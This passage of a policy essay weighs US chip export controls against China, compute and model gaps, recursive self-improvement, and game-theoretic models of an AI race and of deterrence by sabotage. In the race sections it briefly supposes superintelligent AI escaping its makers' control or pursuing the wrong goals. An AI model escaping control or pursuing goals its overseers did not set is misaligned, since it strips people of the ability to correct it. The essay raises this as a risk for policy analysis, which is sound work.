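|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| The same output in H100s | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision calculations per second | 13.5 (B300) | 2 (Ascend 950) |

Somala and Bye (2026), summarising the research in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, with an upper estimate of 6 percent. The real gap is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

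A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than anything else. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Satellite images are consistent with this. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably there. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (likely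 range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Estimates of national totals vary more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States nine times China's AI compute. Dan Wang put it at about seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. But in December 2025 ITIF put the American share of world capacity at 44 percent and China's at about a quarter, a ratio of less than two to one. ITIF's figures cover computing power across data centres, which probably includes many ordinary servers, so the higher ratios are the better guide for training AI.

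The gap in models is much smaller. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Wang estimates a gap of six to nine months for November 2026. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That is compatible with a lag of several months, since a few points on a test can take months to gain.

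Forecasts that China was about to catch up have been inaccurate so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. On Epoch's index, the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released that November and December, scored about the same as a small OpenAI model from April. RAND's argument that the larger American advantage was in the total number of chips was better supported.

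### Whether China needs the H200

The Council on Foreign Relations and ITIF published opposite views of the H200 decision in December 2025. In the Council's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States is clearly ahead. He thinks China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. If Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

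The rule that followed allowed much less than that scenario. Tang and Tran cite a limit of just under a million H200s, which would add slightly more computing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026. This is still a large addition, and they agree with McGuire that it would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

ITIF says China does not need the H200. It argues that China already has more computing capacity than it uses, and it cites the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia, who said electricity was a tighter limit on AI than chips. It also thinks comparisons of single chips miss Huawei's strategy of linking thousands of weaker chips into one system. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 would have 8,192 chips and, by ITIF's figures, 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's competing system.

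McGuire replies that he expects Huawei to be able to build about 600 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 of its own. Even if each Huawei system had 6.7 times the computing power, 600 would match only about 4,000 of Nvidia's. The point about electricity also works against ITIF, because a country with spare power and few good chips gains more from imported chips than a country without the power to run them. ITIF also reports strong demand for the H200 among Chinese companies, which would be surprising if they had more computing power than they needed.

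McGuire makes the stronger case on whether the chips are useful, but he is less convincing on how far they would close the gap in models. Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, although China has a small fraction of America's compute, so model quality depends less on compute than his argument suggests. That link may tighten as training requires more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 25,000 processors, and that experts think the number could reach millions by 2030. Horinger would have had more than enough processors to train GPT-4, but it would have far too few for a model that needs millions.

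### What one purchase is worth

A small example shows how much a sale could matter. Suppose China has 10 units of compute and the United States has 100, and China buys 5 more. The American advantage falls from 10 to 1 to 6.7 to 1. If both countries' compute triples every year, China would have reached 15 units without the purchase after

ln(1.5) / ln(3) = 0.37 years

so the purchase saves it about 4.4 months. The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would make the purchase worth 4.1 months. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found slower growth of about 2.5 times a year in the chips sold each quarter since 2024. At that rate it is worth 5.3 months.

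The American advantage then depends on whether the sales continue. The table shows this advantage under four patterns of sales, with the months China has gained in brackets. It assumes that chips never wear out and that both countries' other compute triples each year.

| China's purchases | At first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units, once | 6.7 (4.4) | 8.6 (1.7) | 9.5 (0.6) | 9.8 (0.2) |
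| 5 units every year | 6.7 (4.4) | 7.5 (3.1) | 8.6 (1.7) | 9.3 (0.8) |
| Enough for its imported stock to triple yearly | 6.7 (4.4) | 6.7 (4.4) | 6.7 (4.4) | 6.7 (4.4) |
| Enough for its imported stock to grow sixfold yearly | 6.7 (4.4) | 5.0 (7.6) | 3.3 (12.0) | 2.0 (17.6) |

A single sale of chips has almost no effect on the lead within two years, because newer chips soon far outnumber the ones sold. Sales erode the lead steadily only if they grow faster than the rest of the chip supply. An objector should therefore worry less about the chips in one shipment than about the precedent it sets for Washington to keep relaxing its licensing policy.

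Unlimited sales could have started that erosion quickly. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would have reduced this to at most 6.7 times. IFP also warned that the H200 competes with newer chips for memory and packaging, so some sales would reduce American supply. In the example, taking China's 5 units from the American 100 lowers the ratio further, to 6.3.

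Extra compute does not speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. By the same rule, China's 50 percent increase in compute would speed up its research by a little over 20 percent.

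A few months could still decide the outcome if the first country to build AI capable of improving itself could turn it into a decisive advantage before its rival caught up. Suppose that this would take five months, that American models are seven months ahead, and that the purchase takes a full 4.4 months off this lead, leaving 2.6. The United States would then have enough time without the sale but not with it. The sale changes the outcome only if the time needed is between 2.6 and seven months, because the United States would succeed anyway if it needed less and fail anyway if it needed more. Nobody knows whether the time needed is in that range, and an objector can reasonably say that $600 million a quarter is too little to justify the risk.

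### Winning back a lead

Chips sold by mistake would eventually become obsolete. IFP found that developers had used each recent generation to train frontier models for roughly four years, and it expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year. But China would keep the models it trained in the meantime and whatever its engineers had learned.

Renting chips to Chinese companies is easier to reverse than selling them. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Tencent had agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. By Cottier and Bye's conversion, Tencent's contract alone was worth about 37,500 H100s, nearly half of Horinger. But these chips never entered China, so a licensing rule like the one Washington issued that November can still apply to them.

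*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, offers the most direct evidence on whether Washington could reopen a gap in compute. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. If Washington cancelled the H200 licences and enforced its rules on smuggling and renting, the American advantage in 2027 would be 12 times instead of six. If it took a looser approach and let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to five or three times by 2030.

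So Washington could undo much of the effect of loose controls within about a year. Rhodium's figures for 2030 fit the objection less well, though, because by then the US lead depends about as much on Chinese chip production as on US controls. Tight controls would leave the United States with 17 times China's compute if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. Loose controls and slow Chinese growth would also leave it with five times.

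The same figures give reason to doubt one of the objectors' darker forecasts. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up with the frontier because Washington failed to close loopholes in its controls. But even in Rhodium's worst case, the United States still has three times China's compute in 2030. To make up the difference, China would need better algorithms, stolen models or a more concentrated effort. A more concentrated effort is possible, because the Chinese government could pool its compute in one project while American compute remained divided among companies.

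A lead in models would be easier to regain than a lead in compute. Parrack argues that the United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety and then recover it, since it could put twice as much compute into research as China does and still use the rest for safety and security. A lead in chip manufacturing is the hardest to regain. Huawei is still years behind despite state support and an enormous captive market, and the United States might find it similarly hard to catch up if it lost access to the factories that make its chips. Selling H200s, however, gives China chips but not the ability to make them.

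### How AI that improves AI could make a small lead last

All of this assumes that progress continues at roughly its present pace. The objectors' best reason for doubting that a lost lead could be regained is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same faster. Rhodium describes it as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI to write code for years, while a model that builds its successor without human help is not yet possible but may be close.

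AI self-improvement could widen the leader's advantage in ability even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose that two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, it would be eight times as capable. The follower would make the same gains six months later, and the gap in ability would shrink again once progress slowed. The lead would become permanent only if something stopped the follower from continuing along that path.

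A country that loses its AI lead might be unable to regain it if its rival has more compute. The rival could run more AI researchers and more experiments, so its AI would improve faster, which would make each of those researchers better. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects such a self-reinforcing cycle to make it increasingly difficult for other countries to close the gap. The leader could also use the months when it is far ahead to disable its rival's project or win a military advantage. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential essay from 2024, predicted that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be as decisive in war as nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that the crucial period would fall in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers were still trying to catch up.

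If those dates are about right, the usual reassurance that chips become obsolete in a few years is much weaker, because a chip sold in 2026 would still be useful when it mattered most.

One of the three main reasons to doubt that a lead would last is that followers can copy the leader. In written testimony to the House China committee, Kyle Chan described distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, as one way Chinese labs make up for their shortage of compute. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Theft would be even quicker. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take the models or the methods behind them overnight, and adds that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

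A country that falls behind can regain only so much ground by copying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the American government and American AI companies were both restricting the methods Chinese developers had relied on. A company could also keep a self-improving model to itself, which would leave rivals no answers to learn from. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, brings a follower closer to the leader but not ahead of it. But if the United States fell behind, it could copy too, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. They might stop if they were winning, and Alibaba already offers its large Qwen3-Max only as an online service.

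Bottlenecks outside compute are another reason a lost lead might be regained. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for an experiment to finish, a power station to open or a factory to produce a chip. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to compensate for its inferior manufacturing, but Epoch does not expect an AI chip that uses this method until 2030. Such delays would slow the leader as well as the follower, giving the follower time to catch up.

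The last reason is that new technology spreads slowly through an economy. After the first power stations opened, American factories took about 40 years to get most of their power from electric motors, largely because owners had to redesign the buildings. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power more through how widely countries adopt them than through which country invents them first. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models would have little effect on national power.

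But slow adoption does not necessarily favour the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. According to The Next Web's account of the Stanford index, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than frontier capability, partly because they are limited in what they can buy. An objector who fears losing the AI race might have more reason to worry about Chinese factories than about a Chinese superintelligence, and chip controls would address only part of that danger.

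The evidence so far favours the sceptics, since Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones throughout the period of chip controls. But people still directed most AI research during that period, so the evidence cannot rule out what the objectors fear.

Even a large lead in AI would not necessarily let a country impose its will. China has nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI could dictate terms to it only if the leader could find China's submarines and missiles, stop the missiles in flight or disable the systems that launch them, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not dictate terms to Stalin. AI might eventually give a country more leverage than the early atomic bomb did, but that requires hardware at sea and in orbit as well as a capable model.

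### Why neither side can promise restraint

Suppose a decisive advantage is possible after all. The objectors conclude that the United States must gain it first, but China can use the same reasoning to conclude that it must do so itself.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. It will have reason to abandon today's deal once it can demand a better one, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its word.

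A simple case shows how this can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Two states divide something worth 1 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 0.1 and the winner keeps everything from then on. The declining state would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now and a 10 percent chance next year.

- If it fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- If it waits, the most it can get this year is 1. Next year a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rising state need not offer it anything, and its total is at most 1.

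The declining state therefore fights, even if the rising state gives up everything in the first year. Both would do better if the rising state promised the declining state 0.6 each year and kept the promise. The declining state would get 1.2 in total instead of the 1.1 it could expect from war, and the rising state would get 0.8 instead of 0.7. But neither can rely on the promise, because the rising state would have no reason to keep it in the second year.

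Objectors apply this to China, and with good reason. If Washington accepted parity, Beijing might sincerely promise not to exploit it, then change its mind after pulling ahead. A self-improvement threshold worsens the problem by making the shift in power larger and faster.

But the United States is currently most likely to reach the threshold first, so China has more reason to fear a broken promise. Amodei's entente would give Beijing a share of the benefits after the democracies have won, when nothing would oblige them to provide it. In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, democracies set the rules for AI. Pottinger and Gallagher's idea of victory is a China free from communist dictatorship. A Chinese official could read all three and conclude that an American advantage would threaten the Communist Party's survival, even if American intentions were peaceful.

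The objectors can reply that China is more dangerous than the United States. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, and elections and courts limit what an American president can do. These are good reasons for America's allies to want it to win. They are less reassuring to Beijing, which would have to rely on the restraint of future American presidents.

Of the three forms of accommodation, selling chips eases China's fear by increasing America's. Accepting parity does the same on a larger scale, and parity might be unstable, because either country could suddenly pull ahead. A pacing deal could reduce both fears by making each change in power smaller. In the example, if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, the rising state would have to offer it at least 0.4 in the second year. The declining state could then get as much as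 1.4 by waiting, so it would have no reason to fight. This is the best theoretical argument for pacing, provided each side can check whether the other is keeping the deal.

### Sabotage in place of trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the same problem. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage would sabotage the rival's project rather than wait to see how the rival used that advantage. It could begin by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

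*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In this standoff, no state could expect a bid for dominance to succeed, because the bid would invite an attack. The paper recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable by agreeing which acts would bring which response and by building data centres far from cities. It does not argue only for restraint, since it also recommends keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors and making more chips in the United States.

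If the United States and China could each sabotage the other's attempt to turn an AI lead into dominance, the irreversibility premise would be much weaker, because China could overtake the United States without becoming dominant. But the objectors' plan to win the race would also fail, since China could sabotage it.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out in 2025 that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence or which step should trigger a response. And sabotage might only delay a project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, argued that drawing the line where AI begins to improve itself would be too late, since events could then move faster than governments can respond. Oscar Delaney of the Institute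 for AI Policy and Strategy noted that the theory requires China to expect a superintelligent America to overpower it and to be willing to attack, and the United States to back down instead of retaliating.

The last condition is the most worrying. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under this scheme it would threaten to attack a country that has so far only trained a model. That country might treat the bombing of its data centres as the start of a war. A defender could reply that deterrence has often worked even though states seldom draw sharp red lines. That may be true of slow crises, but a threshold lasting a few months would leave little time for the probing and signalling that helped the superpowers understand each other.

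Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to locate the Horinger campus and estimate its power, and a rival's intelligence agency could presumably do better. But their highest estimate of its compute was about four times their lowest, and images of the outside can't show what the chips inside are training. Chinese companies have also trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent's contract is with a Japanese provider. To sabotage one of those training runs, Washington would have to attack a data centre in a friendly country, when it could instead tell the owner to cut off the customer.

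## Whether firmness is safer: the security dilemma reply

If Chinese officials expect the United States to exploit a decisive advantage, they have good reason to speed up China's AI programme, and American firmness could strengthen that reason. This is the restrainers' main reply to the objectors' premise that standing firm is safer than making concessions. Refusing to sell chips or slow down may protect the American lead, but it may also convince Beijing that it is racing for its survival and does not have time to be careful.

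### Deterrence and the spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two sides of this dispute in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an ambitious state that doubts its rival's resolve, so concessions encourage that state and firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, conflict comes from mutual fear, as in a security dilemma, and firmness makes both states less safe. Objectors who cite Munich use the deterrence model, while advocates of restraint who cite 1914 or the 1941 oil embargo use the spiral model.

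The spiral also depends on a government wrongly assuming that its rival knows it means no harm. When the rival arms anyway, the government concludes that the rival must be planning aggression, since the rival seems to have nothing to fear. An American official who sees the chip controls as a precaution could make this mistake about China's drive to build its own chips.

Jervis did not think either model was right in general. People who applied the spiral model to the Soviet Union usually agreed that firmness would have been right against Hitler, so they disagreed with Cold War hawks largely about what the Soviet Union wanted. Likewise, the firmness premise about AI is much more plausible if China is an expansionist state than if it is a security seeker, so an objector who defends the premise must make some claim about China's aims.

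For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found evidence of this kind of thinking among ordinary people in both countries. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view, and found that scholars had overstated its benefits. It could even backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their own's identity or goals. Someone who already believes that Beijing wants to dominate Asia may find that belief more vivid after imagining Beijing's plans. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns about the risks of relying on empathy to correct misperceptions.

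These results support the restrainers' explanation of the problem more than the solution they usually propose. The results concern the public. Officials with better information might reason differently, but they also have to defend their policies to the public.

### Whether AI favours the attacker

Even two states that want only security can end up in a spiral of hostility. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

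| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look the same | Most dangerous. Even a peaceful state has reason to strike first | A spiral is possible, but each state can be safe without outmatching the other |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and a build-up gives warning | Safest. A state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

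AI does badly on the second variable because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. The same model can help a factory design a part, a bank repair its software and a spy break into the bank. When Anthropic's Mythos finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's owner can fix it or an attacker can exploit it. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that when states cannot distinguish offence from defence, uncertainty about a rival's capabilities and intentions pushes all of them to escalate.

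It is also hard to tell who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Each government could therefore enter a crisis believing it would win.

Whether AI favours attackers is less clear and may differ by field. In biology, an attacker who invents a new pathogen could do great harm before anyone has a vaccine. In cyber conflict, an attacker needs only one flaw, but the defender owns the software and can search it first. The greatest danger would be AI that left a rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for example by finding its submarines.

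James Fearon doubts this. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Both points can be true, since nuclear weapons may keep protecting the United States and China from conquest while AI makes each more nervous about losing that protection.

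Chip controls are ambiguous in the same way as the models. Washington may be withholding H200s to keep them out of Chinese weapons or to hold back China's whole economy, and Beijing cannot tell which from the controls alone. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead suggested the second purpose as much as the first.

### Two kinds of race

Game theorists describe a race with a table of payoffs. Each country either races or holds back, and a higher number means a better result. In the tables below, the American payoff comes first.

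The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

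The second game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| The United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States should hold back when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when p is at least two-thirds. In this game a promise can help, because neither country wants to break it as long as it trusts the other.

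An expansionist state that would rather exploit a trusting rival than live at peace with it has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Two states seeking security are more likely to be in a trust dilemma, in which they race only because they distrust each other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They begin with what advocates of a race already believe, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that, if these beliefs are right, racing is dangerous in three ways:

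- War: China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. It might not attack if it knew nothing of the danger, if the United States kept the project secret, or if China expected to win the race itself. But an unaware China gives the United States no reason to race, secrecy is unlikely to last, and a close race leaves no time for safety.
- Loss of control: AI that could defeat any army would be ruinous if it escaped its makers. The very fast progress needed to outrun every rival would also leave little time to learn how to control it.
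- Concentrated power: Whoever controlled such a system could overpower Congress and the courts as well as China, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should strongly prefer mutual restraint. Their payoff table gives each country 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race. Two entries in the printed table are swapped, which makes holding back look best whatever the rival does, but the text describes the game correctly. With those entries corrected, a country should hold back if there is at least a one-ninth chance that its rival will too. This threshold is much lower than two-thirds, which explains why they think even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

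### Testing the trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that states care above all about survival. Objectors deny this about China. But the argument depends on the assumption less than it seems to, because an expansionist government also has to survive. Beijing could want to dominate Asia and still prefer mutual restraint to a race that might end in nuclear war or an AI that nobody controls. The argument requires that China fear disaster more than it wants victory, which might be true of an ambitious state.

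The security dilemma reply also depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought it would be easy to control, they might see a prisoner's dilemma where Americans saw a trust dilemma, and American restraint would then let them win.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational even for a country that fears losing control of superintelligence. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it builds one. A deal would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. A deal that reduced that chance to 12 percent would make the world safer only if the United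 States kept to it against its own interest.

The argument also covers only part of the dispute about accommodation. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. A president could accept their whole argument and seek a pacing deal while refusing to sell China any H200 chips. Their case therefore supports a pacing deal much more strongly than it supports chip sales or parity.

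### How the chance of losing control changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, calculates how dangerous AI has to be before restraint makes sense. Let W be the value of winning the race, which is also what the loser suffers, and D the harm to each country if the winner loses control of its AI. Let q be the chance that this happens. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get zero. A country whose rival holds back should also hold back if

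q > W / (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, q only has to be above 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1 percent.

With the same payoffs, even a country that meets this condition should hold back only if the chance that its rival is holding back is at least (1 − q)W / (qD).

| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if disaster is 3 times as bad as winning is good | 9 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
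|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Race regardless | Race regardless | 19 percent |
| 10 percent | Race regardless | 100 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 percent | Race regardless | 44 percent | 4 percent |
| 30 percent | 78 percent | 26 percent | 2 percent |

Two officials who agree about China's character could still reach opposite conclusions about a deal to pace AI development if one thinks AI is slightly more dangerous than the other does. Research on AI safety is therefore as relevant as research on China to whether firmness is safer.

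The essay's model also implies that if China is certain to race, the United States does better by racing too, unless it is certain to lose control. This is because the chance of disaster in the model is the same whether one country races or both do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes disaster more likely, since it takes time and money from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to work on safety together. If they are right, joining a race adds a risk that the model leaves out.

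Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line. In their model one country is sure to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work human minds do. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country hurries, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that hurries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

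(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 4, and a careful country beats a hasty one 30 percent of the time. Hurrying then gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so mutual restraint can last if the added danger costs each country more than 1.2.

Washington can affect the gap between A and B, which widens as Beijing grows more afraid of what a victorious America would do to the Communist Party. Pottinger and Gallagher's idea of victory therefore gives Beijing a stronger reason to race, even if firmness on chips makes racing harder.

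*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can be used to estimate how large the risks are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But the race depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the risks.

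### Whether a large lead makes a race safer

The objectors have an answer that does not depend on China's character. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver". The country could give up some of that lead to make its AI safe, as Amodei also proposes. On this view, firmness on chips would make restraint possible later.

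Rendall and colleagues doubt this argument's assumption that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. They also doubt its assumption that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The second doubt applies to one administration. A lead would let a later president choose caution, which parity might not, but there is no assurance that any president would.

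Roussel and colleagues' model allows a more exact test because it includes the size of the lead. Each country can race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause, with no chance of disaster if it wins. Because a paused country can still win, "pausing" is closer to slow and careful development than to stopping. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race. It compares two equal countries with a pair in which the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice.

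| Harm from losing control, compared with the value of winning | Equal countries | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | Both race | Both race |
| 3 times | Trust dilemma | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 6 times | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| 10 times | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm is three times the value of winning, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the follower sees its best chance to catch up. The leader's chance of winning falls from 90 percent to 67 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion", and it is close to the objectors' fear that American caution would help a China with less to lose by gambling. Yet the leader still does better by pausing than by racing, because it avoids most of the danger.

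When the harm from a disaster is six times the value of winning, a clear lead makes restraint easier. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other as equal countries would. The model therefore does not show that parity makes restraint easier, and selling chips to narrow the gap could make it harder. The model also does not show that a bigger lead is always safer, because a follower with little chance of winning must fear disaster more before it will stop.

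### What the restrainers would do

Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, has complained that foreign policymakers often seem unaware of the security dilemma. In *The Geopolitics of Empathy* (2021), he recommends that leaders try to see a dispute as their rivals do, without necessarily agreeing with them. The experiments by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek suggest that this advice is harder to follow than it sounds, at least when people already feel threatened. It may be more useful for helping analysts predict Beijing's next move than for making the public less hostile.

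The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, proposed in *Active Denial* (2022) that American forces in Asia prepare to stop an attack from succeeding instead of trying to dominate the region. This applies Jervis's second variable by making it easier for Beijing to see that defensive forces are defensive. In *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* (2024), the institute's Jake Werner distinguishes competing with China from shutting it out of markets and technologies, and argues that exclusion leads towards conflict.

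The chip controls count as exclusion under Werner's distinction. An objector can answer that any chip Washington could sell to help China's economy would also help its army. The approach in *Active Denial* is easier to apply to how the United States uses AI than to what it sells. Washington could fund AI that repairs software and detects new diseases, and hold back from AI designed to find Chinese submarines. Rendall and colleagues say favouring defensive forms of AI may be more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities, although they think researchers still have to work out whether it can be done.

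The most detailed proposals come from Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, which RAND published that October. The report does not treat the rivalry as a misunderstanding. It says that China has some aims hostile to American interests, and that the United States must resist Chinese bullying. It looks for limited ways to keep the competition from ending in war, and its recommendations on technology include:

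- Reassurance: Washington would say that it does not seek to hold back China's general economic development, and would welcome trade in many high-tech fields.
- Deterrence: Each country would warn that it would respond at once, and in proportion, to interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories.
- Restraint: The two would limit their use of AI in cyber operations in peacetime, and formalise the agreement between Biden and Xi to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.
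- Talks: They would deepen their dialogue on AI risks, and later plan together for cases in which people lose control of an AI system.

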